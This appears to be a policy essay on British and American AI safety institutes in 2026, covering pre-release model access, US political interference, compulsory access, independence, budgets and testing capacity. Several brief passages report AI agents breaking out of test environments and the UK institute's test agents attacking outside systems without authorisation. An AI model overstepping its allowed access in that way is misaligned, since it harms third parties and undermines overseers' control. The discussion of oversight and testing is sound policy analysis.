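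Voluntary cooperation can give an institute valuable access to models without their safeguards, which companies might offer less readily under legal compulsion. But a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees.

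### How Britain lost early access and got it back

In September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations but not to the UK institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have the model. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

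On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story the next day. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

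The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That concern is reasonable for a model that is very good at finding security flaws, but it is less clear why a close ally's testers had to wait. An official also told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

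Some evidence suggests that the policy was not new. Earlier in the year the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. By July the administration was also deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. The request in September therefore looks more like part of a general attempt to control access than a judgement on the UK institute.

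On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed course and developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) called this "a big win for the UK". The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, but the real gap was longer because Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1 before the Politico story appeared.

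The institute could still test Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models once they were on public sale, as any customer could. But it would have had to test them with their safeguards in place, and too late for the developers to fix anything before launch. It could not test Mythos 5.1 even as a customer.

The institute depended on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies. The government could interrupt the institute's access with a request that seems to have had no legal force, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that either company wanted to stop working with the institute. Even so, the episode is usually told as a lesson about relying on companies' goodwill.

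A British law on access might not have helped much. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. The Commons committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. If British law had required Anthropic to hand over the model and the White House had asked it not to, the company would probably have done as its own government asked.

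An agreement between the two governments might do more, by limiting how long an American review can delay British testing and by allowing the two institutes to test at the same time in urgent cases. The quick reversal suggests that the American government sees some value in British testing or in good relations with Britain. But there is no public sign of a commitment that would prevent another interruption.

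### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the US Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the US centre. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

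The Commerce Department gave a milder account. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. In this version, the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, while Burns was still onboarding.

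Burns's removal within days makes more sense as a result of the quarrel with Anthropic than as a response to a conflict of interest, although the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources. A government could reasonably worry about a director who had recently worked for a company whose models he would test. But Burns's career was publicly known when the department chose him, and the department could have barred him from decisions about Anthropic.

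Fall's departure is harder to interpret. The department confirmed his resignation on 20 July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, but did not publicly explain it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote in a letter (Khanna, 2026) that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both men. The department has not confirmed that Fall was ousted.

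In July, NIST's director was standing in as head, and the department said it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*. The post was still vacant when the Associated Press wrote about the centre on 8 November.

### What the US centre stopped publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that the pause was to last while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. It also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

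The Associated Press story, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad. NIST's list of the centre's news shows several items from after the pause began:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | The centre publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 5 May | It announces its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
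| Later in May | The Commerce Department removes a section of its website about those agreements |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| Between 16 June and late July | The centre publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July | It publishes the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain |
| Late August or later | It posts an item on GLM-5.3 |
| October | It releases practices for handling incidents with AI agents |
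| 24 November | It releases draft guidelines on measuring uplift |

So public assessments of Chinese models resumed within about six weeks, if they ever fully stopped. Work on guidelines continued, and the draft on uplift came out 16 days after the Associated Press story.

The list seems to contain no full assessment of an American model since the joint tests with Britain in late 2024, so the gap began before the pause in June, though the pause may have prolonged it. Reports on Chinese models include American ones, but mainly for comparison.

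Khanna also cites press reports that the centre's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer include findings on propaganda and censorship. Trump's own AI Action Plan had told the centre to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna asked the department to explain by 1 September why the centre's reports had been blocked and the information about its agreements removed.

Criticism also came from the President's own party. In a letter dated 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that reports on weaknesses in DeepSeek's models help businesses avoid unsafe products.

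### Political interference or greater prominence?

By November the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The centre formally remained part of the Commerce Department. An informal reporting line is hard to oversee, because Congress and the public may not know who can change a finding or stop a report.

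Critics quoted in the story fear that the White House could tone down results to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support, which suggests that at least one company finds its work useful, but does not show that the centre is a tough examiner.

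The second view has some merit. The UK institute is also inside government, and its letter to Andy Burnham had an effect partly because the institute could reach the Prime Minister directly. Even a fully independent institute may prevent no harm if nobody in power listens to it.

But Burnham published the letter, including its warnings. In the US, the White House reportedly pushed out a director of the centre because of his former employer, and officials paused its reports. So far there is more evidence of interference than of any benefit from the centre's new prominence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the American system for vetting models has little influence over what happens to them.

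None of this proves that anyone has altered a test result. The centre would give better evidence of its independence if it published an unfavourable finding about an American model from a company the administration likes, and the director who approved it kept the job.

### How car safety and the EU's AI Office compare

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the standards, and the agency doesn't approve each car before sale. It can, however, buy a car and test it without the manufacturer's cooperation, and it can order a recall.

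An institute can buy access to a released model, much as a car safety regulator can buy a car to test, but it cannot order a recall, which would not work for open-weight models anyway. Publishing the test in advance also works better for cars. Designing a car to pass a known crash test makes it safer in that kind of crash, whereas training a model on known test questions may only make its score meaningless. The comparison with cars supports publishing standards and giving institutes power to act after release, but it is less useful for deciding whether testers need access before release.

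The EU's AI Office is a closer comparison. Under the AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model on the European market to provide documents and information. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access through an interface or to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

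| | British and American institutes | EU AI Office | US car safety agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before release | If the developer agrees | No general right to approve or test every model first | No approval of each car before sale |
| Access after release | Public version, or more if the developer agrees | Can demand it | Can buy the car |
| If tests reveal a serious danger | Tell the developer and government | Can require changes or withdrawal | Can order a recall |
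| If the company refuses | No penalty | Fines | Civil penalties |

Even the EU system does not ensure that a public body tests each frontier model before its release. The AI Office's powers are mostly useful once a model is on the market, and they would probably not have applied to Mythos 5.1 while it was available only to selected American organisations. The office is also part of the European Commission, a political body, so it has legal powers but not political independence. There seems to be no public case yet of the office compelling a developer to hand over a model, and its powers are too new to judge by their results.

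### Should access be compulsory?

The argument for compulsory access has four premises:

1. Some frontier models could cause serious harm soon after release, or even while only the developer is using them.
2. Outside testers find some dangers that the developer would have missed or played down.
3. Without a law, testers will sometimes lack access when they most need it.
4. A law would give them that access at an acceptable cost.

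The first premise is plausible, given what models can now do in cyber-attacks and that agents have already broken out of test environments. The second has some support, because OpenAI and Anthropic have described fixing flaws that institutes found, though nobody knows how many the companies would have found anyway. On the third, a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse access, and September's dispute shows that access can also be lost for reasons unrelated to the company. The disagreement is mostly about the fourth premise.

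Legal powers might make companies cooperate less. Companies now send engineers to help testers and often remove safeguards from the models they share. Under a legal duty, a company might provide only the minimum and let its lawyers handle the rest. Araujo and colleagues suggested that companies cooperate partly because they fear stricter rules, and a law would weaken that motive. The law could still set a minimum, including access to models without safeguards, while leaving companies free to offer more. Once the AI Office has used its powers a few times, researchers should be able to compare the access it gets with what companies voluntarily give the British and American institutes.

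Another objection is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. Companies have more reason to influence a body that can fine them or delay a product, and they might do so by hiring its staff, supplying most of its information or lobbying the politicians who fund it. But an institute without powers is also vulnerable. A developer can cut off its access if it is too critical, so it may soften its reports without being asked. NIST describes the US centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that could create a similar problem if helping companies conflicts with judging their products. Compulsory access would remove one source of pressure but probably increase others, so a law requiring it should also include rules on jobs with developers and on publishing results.

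Secrets could also leak. An unreleased model is commercially valuable, and a list of its weaknesses would help attackers. The risk would be serious if ten governments demanded copies of every model, but testers seldom need a copy because they can usually work through an interface. A law could make this the normal method and allow stronger access only in secure facilities. In 2026 the UK institute's test agents attacked outside systems, which shows why any legal right to dangerous models should come with enforceable security standards for the institute itself.

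Compulsory access could also make an institute look responsible for models it has not approved. If officials have seen a model and do nothing, the public may assume that it is safe. The UK institute says that it never endorses a model's safety, but that position would be harder to maintain if it could also stop a release. It would be better to let the institute inspect and warn, and leave the decision to stop a release to ministers or a separate regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable. The committee's list of gaps in British law treats access to models and the power to halt deployment as separate problems.

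It seems worth giving an institute a narrow right of access to models that companies sell or use in its country. The institute could then examine a model even if the developer refused to cooperate, and the drawbacks would be fairly small. A country like Britain, where few frontier models originate, would still need agreements with other governments.

### What would independence require?

An institute with a legal right to test models may still be unable to tell the public what it finds. The case for independence is that test results will sometimes embarrass ministers or companies they favour, and people who control an institute's budget, appointments and publications can suppress those results. Events in the United States have made this a practical concern.

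A law could give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons. It could also require the institute to publish a summary of every major evaluation by a deadline, and let it remove details only if they would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. A separate reviewer with security clearance could check what the institute removed. Public statistics offices offer a partial model, since ministers can pay for official figures without choosing which ones to release.

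Making an institute independent of ministers has drawbacks. Intelligence agencies may share less with it, and officials may find it easier to ignore. It can also make mistakes, and would need to answer to someone for them. These are reasons to protect the director and the publication rules while keeping the institute in government.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's evaluations of frontier models. These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, and several already have secure facilities and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' checks would provide a useful second opinion, but the centres rely on government contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of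 the administration.

### Where American law stands

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws (NPR, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

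Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. If a model scores above a secret threshold, the NSA's director can designate it a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. According to Budd, the NSA's director also decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

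The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, helped keep the process voluntary and the period short after others pushed for compulsory testing, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless argues that the order sets up a substantial system for reviewing models before release. This argument has merit, because the White House showed in September that it could influence companies without a binding rule, and a standing review process gives it another way to do so.

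This informal power has its own drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there is no public definition of a covered model and no published criteria for trusted partners, and that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Some secrecy about the benchmark makes sense, but secrecy about the rules for early access is harder to justify. A good law would limit the government's discretion as well as the companies' discretion.

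The order also leaves the US centre in an awkward position, because its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations while other agencies control the new classified benchmark. Budd wanted the centre and the NSA to work together, which could combine the NSA's knowledge of cyber-attacks with the centre's experience of testing models and its relationships with developers.

Since then the administration has added promises and demands, but there is little public information about how it will enforce them. According to ABC News, Trump asked leading companies in September to accept a voluntary safety pact with "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor the results. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force after meeting company leaders (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). On 9 October the task force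 said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, but it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not.

Binding rules would have to come from Congress. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a mandatory evaluation programme in the Energy Department, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a House committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

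### Where British plans stand

Britain has not given its institute a right of access to models either, though ministers now speak more openly about legislation. On 12 October, the day after news of the American reversal, the AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The speech did not commit the government to a particular bill on such access.

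Narayan argued for expert institutions as well as laws by comparing the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The inspectorate began with four people for thousands of mills. The example also supports giving such institutions some powers, because the 1833 Act allowed inspectors to enter a factory without the owner's consent.

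On 18 November, the Commons committee recommended specific rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. Burnham's principles of 30 November include independent checks on how developers manage risks, but he has not said whether companies would have to submit to them. Governments normally reply to a committee's report within two months, so a clearer answer on compulsory access could come by mid-January 2027.

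## Should the institutes grow to match the pace of AI releases?

In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for its AI safety institute. The US centre was getting about $10 million a year, though most frontier models come from the US. Supporters of expansion in both countries argue that AI is advancing faster than the institutes can test it.

### Budgets and staff

The UK AI Security Institute lists £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff, and teams for policy, operations and strategy. In the 2025 spending review, the government pledged £240 million to the institute, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, enough for about three and a half years at that rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million. If the institute spent the extra money evenly over three years, its budget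 would rise to about £106 million a year, or to about £96 million if it spent the money over four.

The Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. The higher figure combines the up to $10 million that Congress provided for the 2026 financial year with half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology.

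That financial year ended on 30 September 2026, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to the centre's current position. The congressional statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ gives the centre only "up to" $10 million, out of at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI.

The UK institute's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million). The US centre has between a ninth and a sixth as much, depending on whether the loan counts. A public headcount for the US centre is hard to find, but IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $15 million would pay for roughly 40 people if the centre spent it on nothing else.

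### How fast is AI moving?

There seems to be no agreed count of frontier releases, partly because it is unclear which updates count as new models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least four: Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. At that rate, the two companies would release nearly 50 a year, though September may have been unusually busy. By comparison, DSIT reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had tested more than 30 models since it began.

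Computing power and spending are easier to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the AI chips sold each quarter provide about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings, equipment and other capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Their plans for 2026, reported in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. Not all of that is for AI, and much of the AI spending will go toward serving customers rather than training new models.

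| What is growing | Change | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber tasks that models can complete | From under 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, and faster since | 8 months, then a few months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion to as much as $740 billion | 14 months |
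| The UK institute's technical staff | Just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 by mid-2026 | 15 months |
| The US centre's appropriation | About $10 million in both the 2026 financial year and November 2026 | No growth |

The UK institute has grown about as fast as the companies' spending but more slowly than the AI abilities it measures. This does not mean that it should have grown faster, because an institute's workload depends on how many models might be dangerous and how much work each one takes to test. Running the same model in a second data centre, for example, doesn't require more testers.

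Better models make each test harder to prepare. To find out whether a model can complete an attack that would take an expert 20 hours, someone has to build a task of that length and check that it works. These tasks also become too easy as models improve. Within a year, models went from struggling with the UK institute's cyber ranges to completing one of them.

Results also go out of date sooner because open-weight models are now closer behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute estimates the gap on cyber tasks at only four to seven months. If the institute reports on a closed model two months after its launch, between a quarter and a half of the warning time before open-weight models catch up has already passed.

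### What 40 testers can cover

An institute with 40 testers who each work 44 weeks a year would have 1,760 staff-weeks a year. If a full test takes 50 staff-weeks, the institute could complete about 35 a year, which is enough if developers release 35 important models. If releases rose to 70, it could either spend about 25 staff-weeks on each model or fully test half of them and leave the rest untested.

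Hiring 40 more testers would restore the original depth. At IFP's rate that would cost about $14 million a year, more than the US centre's whole appropriation. But if releases doubled again the institute would need 160 testers, and then 320. No government is likely to keep that up for long, so it matters how much an institute can gain from working differently:

| Change | Invented assumptions | Result with 70 releases |
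|---|---|---|
| None | The testers divide their time equally | 25 staff-weeks per model |
| Twice the staff | All 80 testers are fully productive | 50 staff-weeks per model |
| Automated testing | Software saves 15 staff-weeks per test; maintaining it takes 200 a year | About 45 full tests |
| Sharing work | Partners do 20 full tests; checking each takes 2 staff-weeks | About 54 full tests, 34 of them by the institute |
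| Automation and sharing | Both of the above | About 63 full tests |

The work that people still have to do limits the gain from automation. Even if software took over 20 of the 50 staff-weeks and required nothing but maintenance, experts would still need the other 30 to probe the model and interpret the results, so the institute could complete 52 tests. The software also has to be reliable. In the international network's Japanese tests, an AI judge missed about half of the unacceptable responses. An institute that replaced people with such a judge would learn less from each test, although it would complete more of them.

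When institutes share testing with each other, a fault in one institute's test gives all its partners the wrong result. Developers may also refuse to let several governments test an unreleased model, so sharing is easiest for open-weight models.

Sorting models by risk could help more than either. The institute might give 70 staff-weeks to each of the 14 most worrying models, 25 to each of the next 21, and 5 to each of the remaining 35. This totals 1,680 staff-weeks and leaves 80 for emergencies. The 14 most worrying models would then get deeper tests than models got before releases doubled, without any new staff.

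An institute that tests only some models in depth must first decide which ones are worrying. A small change in version number is a poor guide, because ability can still jump, as it did in attack writing from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. It would be safer to run the same short set of tests on every model and use the results to choose which ones to test further. The institute should also fully test a few low-ranked models chosen at random, to find out how often the short tests miss a worrying one.

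Models are also released at irregular intervals, a problem that annual totals hide. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out on 22 September. If the imaginary institute had two weeks' notice of three such models, its entire staff could supply 80 staff-weeks, or about 27 per model. With four weeks' notice, it could supply about 53 per model. In a rush like this, two more weeks of access would add as many staff-weeks as doubling the staff, at no cost to taxpayers.

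### What the American proposals would pay for

IFP has published the most detailed plan for the US centre. IFP estimated the staff needed for each task that the Commerce Department and Trump's AI Action Plan had assigned to the centre, then checked its estimates with evaluation organisations. A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year and an "equipped" one $84 million.

| Work | Cost when equipped | What the smaller budget would leave out or restrict |
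|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | Hackathons and joint work with DARPA, the military research agency |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | The wider range of tests and standards |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | Frequent, comprehensive tests; advice on what intelligence agencies should collect |
| Sharing findings and working with industry | $10.2 million | Standards for AI incident response; protecting AI companies' secrets |

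These four items add up to $52 million. The rest covers leadership, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP adds 10% for overheads, then allows 10% of the resulting sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. These figures imply that the equipped centre would have about 185 employees and nearly $6 million for computing.

The $6 million computing budget would pay for some 70,000 runs through a cyber range with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, at about $85 each. For tests of this kind, staff seem scarcer than computing power. That could change if testers greatly raise their token budgets or start training models themselves to see what an attacker could achieve.

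IFP's assumption that evaluations, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates" looks too optimistic. Its plan relies on engineers building them first and then moving to other work. The UK institute's experience with cyber ranges suggests that tests of fast-improving abilities, at least, need replacing sooner. The centre would have to keep replacing its tests, so it would need more than $84 million or have to delay some of its other work.

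IFP also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of the government budget as Britain does. This seems too high. Britain's total public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion, so the equivalent of Britain's £66 million would be about $350 million. In any case, testing a model does not cost more in a larger country. IFP's comparison with the price of one F-35A fighter shows that the government could afford the centre, but not that the centre would be worth the money.

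The President's budget request for 2027 is much closer to the limited plan. It includes $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in AI. Officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and IFP regards that timing as a reason to ask for more.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the centre into law. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than the President requested for 2027. The six-year total of $120 million would also be less than the single funding increase Britain announced in October.

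Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year and another to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both. He acknowledged it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Obernolte thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, and that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers it would benefit from more resources.

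Even if the bill passes with the larger figure, the centre might not get the money. An authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, but a separate appropriation provides the funds. House Appropriations Committee Democrats say the House spending bill for 2027 would cut research at several science agencies, including NIST, the centre's parent agency. They are criticising the other party's bill, and their summary does not establish what the centre itself would receive, but NIST would find it harder to expand the centre if its own budget were cut.

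IFP lists several ways to fund the centre without going through Congress. About 70% of NIST's $1.1 billion research account is flexible, so NIST's leaders could move money to the centre. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9% of that flexible money, leaving less for other laboratories. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies could buy evaluations from the centre or lend it staff. These sources could pay for a quick start, but an institute can't easily offer long-term jobs on a one-off grant.

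Another proposal, the EPIC Act, would set up a non-profit foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. The foundation would be a good way to fund fellowships or shared research, but a bad way to fund tests of donors' own models, because a developer could then threaten to withdraw money as well as access. IFP says appropriations should still pay for the centre's core work.

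### Does the case for expansion hold up?

A fast-moving industry doesn't by itself justify a larger institute. Supporters of expansion also need to show that the institute's tests are useful, that a lack of money is keeping it from doing important work, and that extra money would get that work done better than the alternatives would.

There is reasonable evidence that the tests are useful. Developers have fixed weaknesses that the institutes found, and British ministers have acted on test results. But nobody has measured how much harm the tests prevent, and the hundredth test in a year may be far less useful than the tenth. The evidence for having an institute is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

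The strongest evidence that work is going undone comes from the United States. IFP says, for example, that nobody has the resources to find out whether AI systems already in use on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit. It also says that after Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos.

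A larger budget would not have solved all of this. The infrastructure agency, for instance, lacked access because of poor coordination. But perhaps 40 people is very few for a centre whose tasks include testing American and foreign models, writing guidelines, shaping international standards and advising the rest of government. Cutting some of these tasks would be a reasonable alternative to increasing the budget, but so far the administration has not cut them, and Congress has kept the budget small.

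The evidence of need is thinner in Britain. The Treasury says the additional £120 million is for testing new systems, research and technical standards, so that the country stays "at the forefront" of understanding AI. That is a reason to fund the institute, but it does not explain why it needs that amount. The same package gives £165 million to a biosecurity programme, £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million to cyber defences. Other bodies will therefore provide some of the protection that a bigger institute might have offered.

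ABC News reported that OpenAI called for more money and support for the US centre. OpenAI may value the centre's work, but developers may also prefer one federal tester to many state laws. Obernolte is working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a draft that would provide for a permanent centre and override many state AI laws. OpenAI could benefit from such a bargain, so its support alone should not count for much.

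### Would more money buy better tests?

Money does little for pre-deployment testing if a developer or another government withholds the model. The UK institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1 in September despite its larger budget, and having another hundred testers would not have changed that.

This objection applies to only part of the institutes' work. They can test open-weight models without permission, build tests in advance, run uplift studies with public models and write guidelines. Nearly half of the $52 million in IFP's four categories is for developing evaluations and standards, and most of that work doesn't require unreleased models. A reputation for good work can also bring access, as it has for the UK institute. Governments should still seek longer notice of releases before they pay for a large permanent staff to test closed models, because the staff would otherwise spend much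 of their time waiting for models and then rushing to test them.

The shortage of specialists is harder to overcome. IFP's plan assumes a salary of $195,200, which is the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington and almost exactly equal to the UK institute's maximum of £145,000. IFP wants the US centre to use special authorities to pay senior researchers more. This would help, but their pay would still be far below the multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

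The UK institute added around 35 technical staff a year between 2024 and 2026, with exceptional freedom to hire and strong political support. At that rate, the US centre would need about four years to grow from 40 people to 185. It also starts from a worse position, having lost staff and two directors in 2026. A stable director with a clear mandate might help recruitment more than the first $10 million of new funding.

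Rapid growth can also lower the quality of the work. Suppose the imaginary institute adds 40 testers to its existing 40 all at once. In their first year, the new testers work at half speed, and each takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. The old staff then do the work of 32 people and the new staff the work of 20, so the wage bill doubles while output rises by 30%. That loss should shrink in the second year if most people stay, but with 24-month contracts, like those of the UK institute's senior recruits in 2025, many would leave soon after becoming fully useful.

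The unauthorised actions by the UK institute's test agents showed that mistakes can be dangerous as well as wasteful. An institute that runs twice as many tests with less experienced people could have more such incidents. It would be sensible for institutes to expand the teams that secure test environments and check results before running more tests.

These problems favour steady growth over a sudden increase. For the US centre, the President's $27 million would be a reasonable first step, with a published schedule for moving towards IFP's $84 million as the centre fills posts and completes the work. Recruits would probably value a firm promise of money over several years more than a larger sum that might be withdrawn at the next budget. It would be a mistake to wait for certainty about the ideal size, because a budget of $10 million is well below every serious estimate.

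### Testers outside government

Developers have recently given some outside evaluators extensive access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

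In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These terms are in some ways better than those governments get. The US centre's announced agreements, for example, don't mention a right to publish. Six people who can talk to a company's engineers every day may also notice problems that a larger team testing the finished model through an interface would miss. If such arrangements last, an institute has less reason to repeat the same general tests.

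But a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their visit, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose these evaluators and agreed the terms with them. The arrangements also cover only those two companies. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to invite anyone, and neither METR nor the UK institute can compel it to accept an evaluation.

The private market in AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for the companies that build, buy or insure them, is also growing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a projection of up to $276 billion worldwide by 2030. In Britain the sector has created 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support, and has set up an £11 million innovation fund.

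Such forecasts deserve caution. The British sector would have to grow by about 80% a year to get from £1 billion to £20 billion in five years. Most of its customers will presumably want to know whether a product is reliable and lawful. Testing for that is useful, but very different from testing whether a frontier model could help to spread a virus. Testing firms also have some reason to please the clients who pay them. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers were paying them.

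Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons that the government was building up the institute and also developing a wider assurance sector, according to the record on Westminster Brief. Doing both seems right, provided each does the work it is suited to.

### What only a public body can do

Governments have information they cannot give to most non-profits or companies. To judge whether a model would help someone make a nuclear or biological weapon, testers may need to know which technical obstacles have stopped people before. Sharing those details widely would be dangerous. IFP expects the US centre to develop such tests with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. Public bodies are also the natural choice for checking foreign models against secret intelligence and for testing AI on classified government networks.

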